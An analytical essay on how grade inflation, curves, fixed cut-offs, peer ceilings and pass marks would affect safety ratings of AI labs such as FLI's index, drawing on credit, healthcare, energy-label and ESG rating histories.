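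By April 2010 the agencies had cut 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 to junk, and 91% of those issued in 2007. But a downgrade is another opinion from the same agencies, not a measure of what investors lost. *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008* (Ospina and Uhlig, 2018) found that AAA mortgage securities had lost 2.3% on average by 2013. The subprime ones had lost 0.42%, according to a figure from the paper quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018). Ospina and Uhlig conclude that the AAA ratings were only modestly wrong.

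According to Levin's statement, the expected loss was historically below 0.05% for AAA investments and below 1% for BBB ones. By that rough measure, the subprime AAA securities performed more like BBB, and the average AAA mortgage security did worse than BBB. The original ratings were clearly inflated, but the later downgrade to junk was too harsh for most of the subprime securities.

The correction may have done more damage than the inflation. Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of subprime securities within days of each other in July 2007, and the market for them dried up. Levin thought that if any one event triggered the financial crisis, it was these downgrades. The shock was so large partly because laws and investment rules referred to the ratings, so a downgrade changed what banks and pension funds could hold. Becker and Milbourn point out that such rules work only if a grade keeps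 the same meaning over time, and that the least informed investors are the ones who can't adjust when the meaning changes. No law currently depends on an AI lab's grade, but if a government bought only from labs graded C or higher, inflation in the index would loosen that rule without anyone amending it.

### Tougher standards and falling grades

The agencies appear to have become stricter with ordinary companies during the same decades. Using data from 1978 to 1995, Marshall Blume, Felix Lim and Craig MacKinlay estimated in 1998 what rating a company with a given size, debt and earnings would get in each year. They found that a company with the same figures would get a lower rating in later years. Stricter standards could therefore explain at least part of the fall in US corporate ratings, which many people had attributed to worsening finances.

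Ramin Baghai, Henri Servaes and Ane Tamayo extended the work in 2014 and found that, for companies with the same characteristics, average ratings fell by about three notches between 1985 and 2009, enough to take a company from A+ to BBB+. Defaults had become rarer over the period, so the extra strictness wasn't obviously justified. Lenders seem to have noticed, because they charged the most affected companies less than other companies with the same rating.

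The average grade alone can't show whether grades have inflated. To measure inflation, a researcher has to hold the quality of the companies constant and see whether the grade still moves. If AI labs' practices get worse by 0.30 points in a year while reviewers become more lenient by 0.15 points, the published average falls by 0.15 and the reviewers appear to have kept their standards. The fall in the Future of Life Institute's grades in July 2026 therefore doesn't rule out leniency, and the rise in Anthropic's grade for its safety framework doesn't prove it.

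Holding quality constant is hard when the evidence for it comes from the companies being rated. Philippe Jorion, Charles Shi and Sanjian Zhang argued in 2009 that company accounts had become less reliable over the years, and that this explained most of the apparent tightening of credit rating standards. If a reported profit of $100 million meant less in 1995 than in 1980, an agency that gave the 1995 company a lower rating was allowing for more flattering accounts, not applying a stricter standard.

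### Grades built on self-reported evidence

Ratings can inflate without any payment if the companies supply the evidence. In December 2008 the US government's Medicare programme began giving each nursing home one to five stars. The overall rating started with state inspectors' findings, which Medicare graded on a curve, giving five stars to the best 10% of homes in each state and one star to the worst 20%. A home could then gain or lose stars for its staffing levels and for measures of its residents' health, such as how many had bedsores. For years the homes reported both themselves, with little checking.

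Inspection stars for nursing homes couldn't inflate because they were graded on a curve. Stars for self-reported health measures did inflate, and by early 2015 about four in five homes had four or five stars on those measures. The New York Times reported in 2014 that nearly two thirds of the homes on a federal watch list for poor care had four or five stars for the parts they reported themselves. Real improvement can't explain why some of the worst homes in the country did so well, though some homes had surely improved, and a home can do well on bedsores and badly on something else that inspectors care about.

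Medicare raised the cut-offs for the health measures in February 2015, and nearly a third of nursing homes lost a star overall. In 2018 it replaced the homes' own staffing reports with payroll records, which are harder to inflate. Only the second change dealt with the cause, because a home that exaggerates can meet a higher cut-off by exaggerating more.

Most evidence on AI labs comes from the labs, but four of the nine indicators in the Future of Life Institute's current harms domain are safety benchmarks run by outside groups. If labs were learning to write better accounts of themselves, their grades should rise faster in domains that rely on their own documents than in this one. So far they haven't. Between the last two editions, Anthropic's and OpenAI's grades rose in current harms and fell in risk assessment, which depends heavily on the labs' descriptions of their own tests. Two new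 indicators in current harms make the comparison less reliable, so it would be worth repeating with the benchmark results alone.

### Do easy grades reduce effort?

Lenient grades may also change how hard people work. In 2010, the economist Philip Babcock studied this using three years of course evaluations from the University of California, San Diego, in which students reported their study hours and expected grades. He compared different offerings of the same course by the same instructor and estimated that students would study about half as much when the average expected grade in the class was an A as when it was a C.

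A gap of two full letters is large, so ordinary inflation would have a smaller effect. Some classes may also have had stronger students, who needed fewer hours and rightly expected better grades. Still, Babcock's finding fits the cut-off model's prediction for students aiming for a particular grade.

The effect of leniency on an AI lab would depend on where its score falls relative to the cut-offs. Suppose the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered all its cut-offs by 0.2. OpenAI, with 2.28, would get a C+ without improving. Its next grade would then be 0.22 points away instead of 0.02, so it would have less reason to make a small improvement. DeepSeek, with 0.47, would still have an F, but it would be only 0.03 points from a D- instead of 0.23, so it would have more reason to improve.

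Raphael Boleslavsky and Christopher Cotton argued in 2015 that lenient grading can increase investment in quality. In their model, schools compete to place graduates, and each school chooses how much to spend on teaching and how honestly to grade. When grades are vague, employers rely more on a school's reputation, so a school gains more from being better.

A simplified version shows why. Two schools each send one graduate to compete for a job, and half of each school's graduates are good. If grades are honest, the employer hires the good graduate, or tosses a coin when both are good or both are bad. A school that raises its share of good graduates from 50% to 60% raises its chance of getting the job from 50% to 55%. If both schools give everyone an A, the employer can only go by the school, and the same improvement wins the job every time. (The schools in Boleslavsky and Cotton's model don't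 go as far as giving everyone the same grade.)

This argument applies only if the grader also does the investing, and outside raters don't run the labs. It fits better when labs grade their own models, as Anthropic does in its risk reports. A customer who discounts those reports might give more weight to the lab's general safety record, which would make a good record more valuable. But employers in the model know how good each school is, while labs are rated because customers mostly don't know how good each one is.

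### Resetting the scale

Once grades have bunched at the top, a rater can add new grades above them or reset the scale. The European Union has tried both. Its energy label for household appliances began in the 1990s with classes from A to G. As appliances improved, the A class filled up, and the EU added A+, A++ and eventually A+++. By the late 2010s, almost all models of some products were graded A or higher, and an A+ fridge could be among the least efficient on sale.

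This compression came from real progress, because the appliances did use less electricity, but the label still stopped working well. Stefanie Heinzle and Rolf Wüstenhagen found in 2012 that German shoppers choosing a television in an experiment gave less weight to energy efficiency when the label had the extra pluses than when it ran from A to G.

In March 2021 the EU went back to an A to G scale for fridges, washing machines, dishwashers and televisions, with much stricter limits. A fridge that had been A+++ might now be a C. Under the regulation, the EU must set the limits so that it expects no product to qualify for an A when a new scale starts, and most models to take at least ten years to get there. The EU is also supposed to consider another reset when 30% of the units sold reach class A, or 50% reach A or B.

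The EU wrote down the trigger for a reset in advance, so a manufacturer can't easily complain that a reset is aimed at it. This would help a rater of nine AI labs, because any change to a cut-off looks like a decision about one or two companies. The EU also made manufacturers supply both the old and the new label for four months before the switch. A rater could similarly publish one edition's scores on both scales.

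The index doesn't need a reset of this kind, since no lab has come near an A overall. Leaving the top grade empty is also riskier with labs than with fridges. Engineers could predict roughly how a fridge would reach class A, and manufacturers expected to sell it for more. It's much less clear how a lab would earn an A for existential safety, or who would pay extra for it.

### Who pays the people who assess AI labs?

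AI labs don't pay FLI or SaferAI for their grades and can't hide the ones they dislike, so fees and ratings shopping can't inflate them. SaferAI helped G42 with its safety framework and then scored it, which resembles credit-rating agencies selling advice to companies before rating them, but this is a minor case.

Organisations that test models from the inside are more exposed to developers' influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually give outside assessors non-public information under individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can substantially affect when an assessment happens, what it covers and whether the results are published.

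AI safety evaluation resembles the market for mortgage ratings in two ways. An evaluator that needs a lab's permission to test its next model risks losing that access if it writes a harsh report, even if the lab pays it nothing. And if the lab can influence which results are published, the public sees a favourable selection, however honest each evaluator is.

Any such bias would affect the independent ratings too. FLI's risk assessment domain has indicators for outside testing before release and for independent review of a lab's own evaluations, and the 2026 survey includes six questions on outside testing. FLI also counts Anthropic's commitment to third-party audits as progress, and it recommends independent audits to Google DeepMind and auditing mechanisms to Meta. A lab could get credit for an audit it would have failed with a stricter auditor. FLI's reviewers can guard against this by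 giving credit only when the evaluator was free to publish.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that contracts follow standard terms so labs can't seek out a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a lab and an auditor. They call for urgent research into how auditors could depend less on payment from the companies they audit. They also propose a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the board that oversees US accounting firms. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and would have to follow these rules.

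Illinois will test this. Its law SB 315 requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Much will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors. Companies normally choose and pay the auditors of their financial accounts, although their boards and shareholders have a say. If labs do the same for safety audits, the auditors will be in the same position as the credit-rating agencies.

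Reputation would be a weaker check on AI safety auditors than it was on credit rating agencies. Suppose an auditor charges $2 million and can spot an unsafe lab 80% of the time, and an unsafe lab has a 2% chance each year of a failure bad enough to expose a false report. By Bolton and colleagues' inequality, the auditor would need at least $125 million of future profit at stake to prefer honesty. Moody's had far more. A new firm with perhaps five possible customers probably wouldn't have that much, and losing one customer could cost it a fifth of its income. Legal liability for false reports would help by giving dishonest auditors more to lose.

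### Regrading old evidence

Researchers can check old credit ratings against defaults, but AI safety ratings have no comparable outcome to check against yet. A rater can still measure drift in its own grading by asking its current reviewers to grade the evidence from an earlier edition and comparing their grades with the originals.

Suppose a lab scored 2.00 last year and 2.30 this year. If this year's reviewers give last year's evidence 2.20, they have become 0.20 points more generous, and only the other 0.10 reflects a change in what the lab has shown. If they give the old evidence 1.90, they have become 0.10 points stricter, and the lab's evidence has improved by 0.40.

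S&P's history shows why a rater might avoid applying a tougher model to its old ratings. In July 2006 the agency toughened its model for mortgage securities, requiring 40% more protection against losses for subprime securities rated BBB, but it didn't apply the new model to securities it had already rated. Levin's subcommittee concluded that retesting them would probably have led to downgrades and angry customers. S&P had already delayed a new model for CDOs for over a year while its staff argued about whether to retest existing CDOs. It later adopted a policy of retesting within a year of any change to a model.

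FLI has no paying customers to upset, and it already has most of what it needs to check its grades for inflation. Its evidence sheets are public, nearly all its indicators carried over from December 2025 to July 2026, and six of the seven current reviewers served on both panels. The easiest check would be to recalculate both editions using only those six reviewers' grades, which requires no new grading and would show how much of the change came from reviewers joining or leaving. FLI could publish the averages without revealing anyone's individual grades.

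That wouldn't show whether the six had become more lenient or harsher over time. To find out, they would have to regrade the old evidence. With four reviewers in each of six domains, regrading all eight labs from December 2025 would take 192 letter grades. Regrading only the safety frameworks domain would take 32, and would settle whether Anthropic's B- there reflects a better framework or more lenient reviewers. Regrading the December 2024 edition would be even more informative, since grades rose most in the following year, but its 42 indicators fit the current rubric less well.

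Reviewers who remember their old grades may simply repeat them, so new reviewers should do some of the regrading. Hindsight is harder to correct for. A reviewer who knows that Anthropic later dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally may mark down the 2025 framework that contained it. The regraded score would then be too low, and the lab would seem to have improved more than it did. Reviewers could be told to ignore later events, but people are bad at that. Comparing the result with a lab that had no framework to weaken, such as DeepSeek, would help, because this kind of hindsight is less likely to affect its grades.

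The test also assumes that the standard should stay the same. FLI's 2026 report describes models that find and exploit serious software vulnerabilities without human guidance, which the models of 2024 could not do. Precautions that deserved a C for the older models may deserve a D for the newer ones. A rater that wants its grades to mean "adequate for what this lab is building" should become stricter as models become more dangerous, and regrading would show how much stricter it had become.

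## Should labs be graded against a fixed standard or against one another?

A rater worried about lenient reviewers can grade on a curve, which takes less work than regrading old evidence. If this year's reviewers give every lab 0.2 points too much, the labs' order and their curved grades don't change.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) grades labs against fixed standards and wants its reviewers to expect the same of every company, whatever its size or country. Grading on a curve would protect its index from some errors, but it would also hide some of the changes the index is meant to show.

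### What a curve filters out

Economists have studied grading on a curve mostly as a way to pay people. In 1981 Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen compared paying workers for what they produce with holding a contest, in which whoever produces more wins a bigger prize. Output depends on effort and luck. Some luck affects one worker, and some, such as bad weather on a farm, affects everybody. Shared luck doesn't change who comes first, so a contest cancels it out.

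The same reasoning applies to grades. Suppose each lab's score has its own error, typically 0.1 points, plus an error that all the labs share because the same panel grades them. A lab exactly at a fixed cut-off has a 50% chance of getting the better grade, and so does a lab competing for that grade against an equally good rival. The table shows each of these two labs' chances after it improves by 0.1 points.

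| Typical size of the shared error | Fixed cut-off | Contest with an equal rival |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 76% |
| 0.1 | 76% | 76% |
| 0.2 | 67% | 76% |

Grading labs against one another rewards effort better than a fixed standard does only if the error shared by all labs' scores is larger than the error specific to each lab. Without shared error it does worse, because a lab's grade depends on its rivals' luck as well as its own. Nobody outside FLI knows which error is larger in its index. Rearranging the indicators in 2025 raised several labs' scores at once, which is a shared effect. But in the latest edition, xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point while the top three labs' scores hardly moved, so most of that change was specific to individual labs.

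Contests also work badly between unequal competitors. Suppose OpenAI had to overtake Anthropic, which leads it by 0.38 points, to get a better grade. With an error of 0.1 points in each lab's score, improving by 0.1 points would raise OpenAI's chance only from 0.4% to 2.4%. Lazear and Rosen suggested handicapping the stronger competitor, as in golf, but a rater could hardly do that with safety.

A curve also spreads out compressed grades, but it can turn a tiny difference in scores into a full letter grade. In Winter 2025, Z.ai scored 1.12 and Meta 1.10, and FLI gave both a D. A curve with one A, two Bs, two Cs, two Ds and an F would have given Z.ai a C and Meta a D, suggesting to customers a larger gap than the panel found.

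### The nine labs on a curve

Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older people, once graded dialysis clinics on a curve that would suit FLI's nine labs quite well. The best 10% of clinics got five stars, the next 20% four, the middle 40% three, the next 20% two and the worst 10% one. With nine labs, the nearest equivalent is one A, two Bs, three Cs, two Ds and one F.

The table applies this curve to the Summer 2026 scores. It also shows what FLI's own scale would give if every lab gained 0.5 points, and if every lab lost 0.3. (Mistral has only 0.33 points to lose.)

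| Lab | Score | FLI's grade | FLI's grade, all +0.5 | FLI's grade, all −0.3 | Curved grade in all three cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B | C+ | A |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | B- | C- | B |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C- | B |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D | C |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D+ | F | C |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D+ | F | C |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | D |
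| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | D- | F | F |

If every lab's score rises by half a point, all nine get a better grade on FLI's scale and none fails. If every score drops by 0.3 points, five labs get a lower grade and the number of failing labs rises from three to five. The curved grades stay the same in both cases.

The average score fell between FLI's two latest editions. Curved grades would have shown Meta rising and xAI falling, but not that the group as a whole had got worse.

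Grading on a curve also means that one lab's grade can fall because another lab improved. If Mistral gained 0.15 points, it would overtake DeepSeek and get a D, and DeepSeek would get the F without having changed anything. The curve does give Mistral a much closer target than FLI's scale, where the next grade is 0.37 points away. OpenAI, though, would need to gain more than 0.38 points for an A on the curve, while on FLI's scale it is 0.02 points short of a C+.

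A curved grade can also change because another company leaves, as in the example of the invented labs. FLI picks companies partly by how capable their models are, and it kept DeepSeek for only "one additional iteration" after DeepSeek's models had fallen out of the top ten. If DeepSeek left, a rater using the curve would have to remove a place from one of the bands. If the rater took it from the Cs, Alibaba Cloud would drop to a D.

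A more serious problem is that a curve gives labs a reason to keep safety work to themselves. A lab that publishes a better way to detect dangerous behaviour helps its rivals raise their scores, which could lower its own grade on a curve but not on a fixed scale.

### How a small group can slow down together

In 1985, the economist Andrei Shleifer proposed a gentler relative standard for regulating local monopolies such as water companies. A regulator who pays each company its own costs gives it no reason to cut them. Shleifer suggested paying each company the average cost of similar companies elsewhere, which he called *yardstick competition*. If the others spend $100 per household and one company gets its cost down to $90, it keeps the $10.

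A yardstick grade for a lab would be its score minus the average score of the other labs. Anthropic would get +1.56, because the other eight average 1.10, and Mistral would get −1.06. If Mistral improved by 0.1 points, its grade would rise by 0.1 and each of the others would lose only about 0.01. Every lab would have a reason to make small improvements, even if its score were far from its rivals'. But yardstick grades still wouldn't change if all the labs got better or worse by the same amount.

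Shleifer also warned that the companies might collude. Relative grades make this tempting, because if all the labs do less, they save money and keep the same grades. Suppose a serious safety improvement costs a lab $3 million per edition, and overtaking a rival is worth $5 million. The first lab to make the improvement gains a net $2 million. If its rivals then do the same, the labs return to their original order and each pays $3 million per edition. Labs that expect this may decide not to start, without ever discussing it.

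In a 2005 study, Oriana Bandiera, Iwan Barankay and Imran Rasul found something similar on a British fruit farm. At first the farm paid pickers less per kilo when the average picker in the field was more productive, so each fast worker lowered everyone else's pay. When the farm switched to a fixed rate per kilo, productivity rose by at least 50%. Under the relative scheme, pickers had held back most when working beside friends, but they did not hold back when picking fruit from tall, dense bushes that kept them from seeing one another.

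Labs compete fiercely for customers and staff. But the index covers only nine of them, and they read each other's published policies, so each can easily see whether the others are making changes. A dialysis clinic, by contrast, is one of several thousand and can't expect the others to respond to what it does.

The labs already wait for each other in one important respect. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI announced within days of each other in 2026 that they supported having the option to slow down or pause frontier development. Both attached the condition that well-resourced competitors in several countries, including China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. Competition explains this at least as well as ratings do, and a fixed standard wouldn't remove that competition. But grading on a curve wouldn't penalize labs for waiting.

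### Dialysis stars, from a curve to fixed cut-offs and back

Medicare's star ratings for dialysis clinics are a rare case of a rater trying both methods on the same organisations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, first published them in January 2015, using the curve described above. The patient group Dialysis Patient Citizens objected in *5 Star Ratings* that ranking all the country's clinics against one another was unfair to clinics in places where people are generally less healthy.

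The curve also meant that clinics couldn't show progress as a group. In October 2016 CMS fixed the cut-offs using a baseline year, which, according to its *Planned Changes to DFC Star Rating Methodology*, would let people evaluate changes in performance. Clinics had their own reasons to like the change. DaVita (2016), one of the two chains that dominate the US market, told readers that clinics could now "maintain or improve their star rating more easily".

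Fixing the cut-offs wasn't enough, because some of the measures were themselves relative. CMS judges a clinic's blood transfusions by dividing the number its patients had by the number expected for similar patients that year. The average clinic therefore always gets about 1, even if transfusions rise or fall nationwide. Clinics improved between 2013 and 2014, and CMS calculated that a clinic with a 1 in 2014 would have had about 0.94 by the 2013 standard. It began multiplying the new figures by an adjustment factor before comparing them with the old cut-offs. A rater of AI labs could make the same mistake with a criterion such as "tests more thoroughly than its competitors", which is relative even if the cut-offs are fixed.

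Once the cut-offs were fixed, the top of the scale filled up quickly.

| Stars | Original curve | April 2018, fixed cut-offs | October 2023 reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five | 30% | 53.4% | 30% |
| Three | 40% | 35.2% | 40% |
| One or two | 30% | 11.4% | 30% |

The 2018 figures come from Salerno, Dahlerus and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating national trends in outcomes after implementation of a star rating system*. Most of the improvement came from how well dialysis cleaned patients' blood and how many patients had too much calcium in theirs, two measures that clinics control directly. Death rates and transfusions improved a little, while hospital admissions and the use of catheters, which carry a higher risk of infection, got slightly worse.

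Calling this grade inflation would be too harsh, because the improvement remained when Salerno and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the same definitions in every year. Some of the improvement may reflect better reporting of calcium levels. The study also can't show that fixed cut-offs made clinics try harder, since a separate Medicare payment scheme rewarded the same two measures. But the fixed cut-offs clearly made visible an improvement that the curve would have hidden.

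CMS had expected more clinics to earn high ratings over time. In its *DFC Star Rating Public Comment Summary Report*, from the time of the 2016 change, it wrote that it would have to re-baseline from time to time if clinics kept improving. It acknowledged that patients would then be unable to compare a clinic's new rating with its old one. An expert panel discussed the options in 2019, but the pandemic delayed the reset until October 2023. CMS's *Understanding Measures, Star Ratings, and Quality Outcomes* (2023) records that the reset restored the original shares of clinics at each star level, with 2021 as the new baseline year. A clinic that had four stars under the old cut-offs could drop to three without its care getting any worse.

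Since the reset, clinics' ratings can again rise together until the next one. Another expert panel met in April 2026, but CMS didn't ask it to consider a further reset, according to the agency's *Dialysis Facility Quality of Patient Care Star Rating TEP Summary Report* (2026).

CMS in effect uses a curve every few years to set its cut-offs, then keeps them fixed in between. That works with several thousand clinics, because the middle 40% is a meaningful group. With nine labs it would be arbitrary, because the top 10% would be one lab, Anthropic, and the cut-off for an A would be whatever Anthropic scored that year.

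### How an oil company gets a good ESG rating

Investors use ESG ratings to compare companies on environmental, social and governance matters. Some of these ratings grade companies against one another, and others use a fixed standard. MSCI, the largest rater, compares each company with others in its industry and gives it one of seven letter grades from CCC to AAA. Its competitor Sustainalytics estimates how much financial risk a company has left unmanaged and scores every industry on the same scale, where anything above 40 counts as severe risk.

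Suppose a rater scores oil companies between 2 and 5 out of 10 and software companies between 5 and 9. If it grades each industry separately, the oil company with a 5 gets the best letter and the software company with a 5 gets the worst. This is how the oil company Shell could hold MSCI's second-highest grade, AA, while Sustainalytics rated it high risk. MSCI discloses that its ratings are relative to industry peers, but an investor who sees only the letters could easily conclude that Shell is cleaner than most software companies.

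MSCI also counts only the issues that it thinks could cost a company money. In 2021 Bloomberg Businessweek examined 155 large American companies that MSCI had upgraded, and found only one upgrade that cited an actual cut in emissions. MSCI upgraded McDonald's after it stopped counting the company's carbon emissions, which had been growing, towards the rating. The reporters traced other upgrades to changes in MSCI's method, so some companies rose without doing anything differently.

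A change in method can also alter past scores. Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner compared two versions of the data company Refinitiv's historical ESG scores, one downloaded before it revised its method in 2020 and one after. The median score was 18% lower in the newer version, for the same companies in the same years.

Relative standards can push a company down too. In May 2022 the index company S&P dropped Tesla from its S&P 500 ESG Index and kept the oil company Exxon. S&P picks the better-scoring companies within each industry group, so Exxon only had to compare well with other energy companies. Tesla's score had hardly changed, but other carmakers' scores had risen, and Tesla slipped into the bottom quarter of its group.

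An absolute scale wouldn't settle most arguments about ESG ratings, however. Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon compared six raters in a 2022 paper and found an average correlation of only 0.54 between their scores, compared with over 0.9 for credit ratings from Moody's and S&P. Raters measuring the same thing in different ways accounted for 56% of the disagreement. For example, one might judge a company's treatment of workers by staff turnover and another by lawsuits. Another 38% came from the choice of what to measure, and only 6% from how much weight each category received.

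They also found that a rater that scores a company highly in one category tends to score it highly in others. This suggests that analysts' overall impression of a company affects their judgment of the details. FLI's reviewers face the same risk when they grade a famous lab in several domains. SaferAI's method of scoring 65 criteria may reduce the risk, though a general impression could still influence each score.

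The comparison with AI labs is closest in that an industry-relative letter grade doesn't show how well the industry as a whole is doing. All nine labs are in one industry, and FLI's reviewers judged even its more constructive efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate". Graded on a curve, Anthropic would have an A to advertise. Careful readers would understand that the A meant "best of nine", but people tend to remember only "best".

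### What Europe now makes raters disclose

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), which has applied since 2 July 2026, requires ESG raters to tell the public whether a rating is absolute or relative. They must also publish the industry classification they use, the weights they give to the environmental, social and governance categories, and an overview of their methods and any changes to them. The *Final Report on Technical Standards under ESG Rating Regulation* (2025) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets supervisor, sets out detailed standards for these disclosures.

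Raters must disclose more to their paying users and to the companies they rate. When a change of method, assumptions or data alters a company's rating, the rater has to explain the reasons for the change and its effect on the rating. The Bloomberg reporters had to work these out themselves. Rated companies can also ask to see the data behind their rating and point out factual errors, but have no right to influence the method or the result. Existing raters had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation or, if they were small, to notify ESMA, so it is too soon to know whether the rules have changed anyone's behaviour.

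The rules wouldn't bind FLI even if a regulator decided that an AI safety grade was a governance rating, because they exempt non-profits that publish free ratings for non-commercial purposes. They do encourage these non-profits to follow the transparency requirements where they can. FLI already meets several of the requirements. It describes its grading as absolute, lists its indicators and says which ones are new, but it doesn't report how much a change of method moved each lab's grade. If it had done so in 2025, readers would have known that most of Anthropic's rise from a C to a C+ came from rearranging the indicators.

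### Comparisons that creep back in

FLI's reviewers may be grading partly on a curve without meaning to, because they read all nine companies' evidence side by side and can easily come to treat the typical lab as the standard.

FLI gives reviewers some reference points that don't depend on the labs. The Summer 2026 sheets match indicators to the EU's code of practice and, for the first time, to laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers can therefore compare a lab with legal requirements as well as with its rivals. But FLI tells them that these reference points are background and don't determine any grade.

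It's unclear from the published scores how much reviewers grade labs against one another. Strict curving would have kept the average constant, but it has moved by as much as 0.3 points between editions. Anthropic's score has barely moved in three editions, which could mean that reviewers have settled on about a C+ for the best lab in the field, or that its improvements and declines cancelled out. FLI could test this by asking a few extra reviewers to grade one lab each without seeing the evidence on the other labs. If they graded Anthropic noticeably lower than the panel did, comparison with weaker labs had probably been raising its score.

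Stelling and colleagues found that several of the labs' safety frameworks, which the raters read, also measure risk against what competitors do. Under such frameworks, if one lab lowers its standards, the others' obligations shrink too. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework allows it to consider how much risk a model adds beyond what rivals' models already pose, which the previous version did not. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" make a disaster possible. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that they scored, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already reached the same capabilities.

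Google DeepMind made another change that looks minor but has the same effect. Its older framework had a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and gave doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example. The newer one refers to "historical rates" without dates. As AI speeds up research, the historical rate rises too, so a model would have to do more and more to reach the threshold.

Labs have an argument for relative standards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has pointed out that a lab with fixed thresholds could fall behind competitors that go ahead with weaker safeguards. If the less careful lab ends up with the most customers, the careful lab's restraint may not have made anyone safer. That is a reason for labs to coordinate, and perhaps for a government to set the thresholds. It isn't a good reason for raters to lower theirs, because raters have no market share to lose. Their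 grades are also one of the few ways outsiders can notice that standards are slipping.

### The peer ceiling

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI calculated a standard that falls between grading on a curve and grading against an ideal. For each of their 65 criteria, they took the highest score that any of the twelve companies had earned, then combined those scores using their normal weights. The result, which they call the *peer ceiling*, is 51%, the score a company would get if it adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry. The median company scores 18%, and Anthropic, the highest, scores 34%, one percentage point less than in the July 2025 ratings.

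This imaginary company would have G42's management risk committee, OpenAI's safety advisory group, NVIDIA's regular safety drills and Anthropic's protections for staff who report violations, none of which requires a scientific breakthrough.

| Area | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 28% |
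| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 51% |

A rater could set full marks at 51% instead of 100%. Anthropic would then get 67%, OpenAI 65%, Meta 41%, Google DeepMind 39% and xAI 31%. The grades would spread out more than they do now, and all of the labs could earn full marks by copying one another, which they couldn't do on a curve.

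"Attainable" needs qualifying, because no single company has done all of these things at once, and a practice that works in one company may not work in another. The frameworks also only record what companies promise to do. On 24 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues count as leading in capabilities. A company may find it easier to make promises when its models aren't yet dangerous enough to trigger them. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, received several of the highest governance scores. A rater that wanted a firmer ceiling could count a practice only after some company had carried it out.

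The ceiling also depends on what the labs do, although much less than a curve does. A typical lab can get worse without changing the ceiling, but the ceiling falls if the only lab with a good practice abandons that practice. Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally in February 2026, after SaferAI had finished scoring. If the old wording had earned the highest mark on any criterion, recalculating the ceiling would lower it and make every other lab look slightly better.

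A ceiling that moves with every edition also rewards copying more than invention. Suppose Anthropic adopts a competitor's practice worth five points. Its score rises from 34 to 39 out of 51, or from 67% to 76%. If it instead invents a practice worth five points that no other company has, the ceiling rises to 56 and its score rises only to 70%. The next lab to copy the invention would gain more than Anthropic did.

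A rater could fix both faults by calculating the ceiling once, keeping it for several editions, and only ever revising it upwards. Labs would know the target in advance. A lab would gain as much from inventing a practice as from copying one until the next revision, and a lab that abandoned a good practice would lower only its own grade.

Even a fixed ceiling is of little use where the whole industry is weak. In risk analysis and evaluation, which includes deciding how much risk is acceptable, the ceiling is 28%. OpenAI scores 28% and would get perfect marks, and Meta, at 27%, would come close. Yet every company scores below 25% for defining, in terms outsiders could check, how much risk it will accept.

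Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps have different causes. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so labs could adopt most good governance practices now. For risk analysis, the methods may not exist yet. A rater could reasonably expect every lab to get close to the 75% ceiling for governance within a year or two, and mark down those that don't. For risk analysis, the rater would have to keep measuring labs against the aspirational standard, because labs that copied one another's practices would score at most 28%.

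## What do pass/fail marks and tiers do differently from letter grades?

SaferAI's peer ceiling takes the best practices already in use and treats them as full marks. In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, made a pass mark out of similar material. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards sets out the attacks that a leading AI model should withstand, and it rests entirely on defences that developers already use in their products. (Safeguards here are the technical measures that stop a model from helping with, say, a biological weapon or a cyberattack, even when a user tries hard to get that help.)

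A fail on this standard is more informative than a pass. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), passing doesn't certify a model as secure. Failing, however, means that attackers can defeat the model with techniques its competitors already defend against, so the lab can't argue that the problem is too hard.

### What a floor is good for

A pass mark is easy to put into a contract or a law, because a buyer or a judge needs a yes or a no. If a government required a C+ from the Future of Life Institute (FLI) instead, its choice of supplier would depend on the judgment of seven reviewers, and OpenAI would have become ineligible in July 2026 over a drop of 0.03 points. Pass marks also produce near misses, but a supplier can test its product against a written list of requirements before bidding. FAR.AI suggests using its standard for public procurement and for deciding which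 models need the most testing.

FAR.AI's main argument for a minimum standard is that attackers can choose which model to use. Someone whose request one model refuses will probably try another, so everyone's safety depends on the weakest model attackers can reach. Suppose four models have safeguards that score 90, 90, 20 and 10 out of 100. Raising one of the best to 100 improves the average, but attackers can still use the weak models. Raising the two weak ones to 60 lifts the attacker's easiest option from 10 to 60. A pass mark of 60 encourages this second change, because only the two weak models would fail.

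That argument doesn't apply to every risk. If one lab has a 4% chance each year of losing control of a model and another has a 1% chance, the combined risk is about 5%, and halving either lab's risk would reduce it. A pass mark of 2% would give the lab at 1% no reason to halve its risk.

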